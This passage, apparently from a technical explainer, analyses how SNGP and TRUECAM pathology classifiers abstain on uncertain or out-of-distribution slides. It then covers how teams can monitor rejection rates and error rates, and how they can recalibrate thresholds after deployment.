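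About half of the improvement came before any abstention. SNGP raised accuracy from 84.3 to 87.5 percent, and removing the mixed tiles raised it to about 90 percent, or about 9 errors in 89 patients. The model then abstained on 15 patients, which removed about 5 more errors. By this estimate, it would have classified about two thirds of those 15 patients correctly.

A stricter target means many more abstentions. At 99 percent coverage, SNGP without tile removal had an error rate of 1.9 percent on its definite answers, which the paper also describes as one error per 100 patients. These figures are consistent only if most patients get no definite answer, and the paper's comparison with a dropout model confirms this. SNGP gave 7 more patients a single correct diagnosis than the dropout model did, an increase of 23.4 percent, so it must have diagnosed about 37 of the 89 correctly and abstained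 on more than half. Removing the mixed tiles did not increase the number of correct single diagnoses.

On CPTAC, a second collection that the models had not trained on, the same calculation gives about 66 correct diagnoses among 316 patients. The system therefore referred almost four in five patients to a pathologist. The threshold for CPTAC came from 100 labelled CPTAC patients, so a hospital that wants the same guarantee has to label a sample of its own patients.

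A sample of 100 is barely enough for 99 percent coverage. The threshold is then the largest of the 100 scores, so it depends on a single patient. About one such sample in 20 would give true coverage below 97 percent.

#### OOD slides

The researchers used 218 slides of normal tissue taken from near tumours as OOD inputs. This test is realistic because a laboratory could submit such a slide by mistake, and hard because the tissue comes from the same organ. For each slide, they compared 1 minus the average top probability of its tiles with a score based on SNGP's standard deviation on its most familiar tiles.

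| Model | AUROC, probability score | AUROC, GP uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 with SNGP and tile removal | 0.960 | 0.910 |
| UNI with TRUECAM | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| CONCH with TRUECAM | 0.854 | 0.993 |

The GP's uncertainty was the better score on features from UNI and CONCH, two networks pretrained on large collections of pathology images, but the worse one on features from Inception-v3. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggested that this may be because better features make distance to the training data more informative. The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the OOD slides to choose the better score for each model.

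When half the slides were OOD and TRUECAM did not screen them, coverage fell from the intended 95 percent to 47.7 percent. The mix of slides explains almost all of this drop, because neither cancer type is correct for normal tissue, and half of 95 percent is 47.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining 52.3 percent as incorrect diagnoses, but that overstates the harm if some of those slides were assigned both cancer types, which they count elsewhere as an abstention.

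With Inception-v3, catching 98 percent of the OOD slides brought coverage back to 93.1 percent but also refused 13.1 percent of the familiar slides. The earlier version of the paper used a different OOD set, cancers from other organs, and catching 99 percent of those meant refusing 39 percent of the familiar cases. The share of familiar inputs refused when catching nearly all OOD inputs can thus vary greatly with the OOD data and the exact target.

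TRUECAM compensates for the OOD slides that still get through by adding conformal risk control, which here lowers the threshold for including a cancer type in the prediction set until overall coverage reaches 95 percent. If equal numbers of familiar and OOD slides arrive and the detector has the error rates above, about 2 percent of the slides that pass are OOD. The prediction sets then have to cover about 97 percent of the familiar patients to reach 95 percent overall, so the sets grow and the system abstains more often.

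In the tests, this kept coverage close to 95 percent as the proportion of OOD slides changed. However, the adjustment relies on calibration data with the same share and kind of OOD slides as the hospital will receive. Also, if more than 5 percent of the slides that pass are OOD, no threshold can achieve 95 percent coverage. With the detector above, that happens at about 2.3 OOD slides for every familiar one.

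In tests with pretrained networks on five further datasets covering other cancers, TRUECAM beat the original models in 65 of 80 comparisons. The average reduction in error, with each class weighted equally, was only 6.8 percent. No study has yet measured how pathologists work with its abstentions or whether patients benefit, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Checks after deployment

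The rejection rate is the easiest quantity to monitor because it requires no labels. Suppose a team sets the threshold to reject 5 percent of 1,000 held-out inputs, and the system then receives 1,000 similar inputs a week. The weekly rate will usually vary by chance between about 3 and 7 percent. A rate of 10 percent is a strong sign that the inputs have changed.

The rejection rate can stay steady even when the system is receiving unfamiliar inputs. If the feature extractor maps a new kind of input onto familiar features, the variance will be low and the system will answer. The team therefore also has to check the answers in a random sample of accepted cases.

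For example, experts could label 200 accepted cases each month. If the true error rate is 5 percent, they should find about 10 errors. An alarm set at 16 or more errors would go off by chance in about 5 percent of months. If the error rate rose to 10 percent, the alarm would go off in about 86 percent of months. Experts should also label a smaller random sample of rejected cases to see how many correct answers the rule rejects. Teams should break down both checks by site, device and patient group, since the overall average can stay stable while the system keeps rejecting cases from one group.

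Rejected cases also make useful training data. Zhang and colleagues propose that pathologists label them and that developers use the labels to improve both the model and its error guarantee. However, updating the guarantee by adding only rejected cases to the held-out set breaks exchangeability, because these cases are harder than average. A variance threshold computed from that set would be too high and let too many inputs through. The held-out set should remain a random sample of all the familiar inputs the system receives, whether or not it answered them.

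Retraining always requires a new threshold, even if accuracy stays the same, because it changes the features and the scale of the variance. For example, if SNGP is retrained on a much larger dataset, its variance shrinks and the old threshold would reject far too few inputs. The new threshold has to be set using data that was not used to train the model.

Before using a model at a new site, a team can run the OOD score on a batch of local data. Zhang and colleagues did this with CPTAC. They excluded slides that scored above a threshold that would flag 20 percent of familiar slides, and accuracy on the rest improved. They did not find out what caused the difference between CPTAC and the familiar slides.

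If a new scanner raises the rejection rate from 5 to 30 percent, resetting the threshold on the new images will bring it back to 5 percent by accepting images that the old threshold rejected as unfamiliar. The error rate on these images may be much higher, so experts should label a sample of them before the reset takes effect. If errors are too frequent, the model needs retraining on images from the new scanner, and until then the higher rejection rate is correct.
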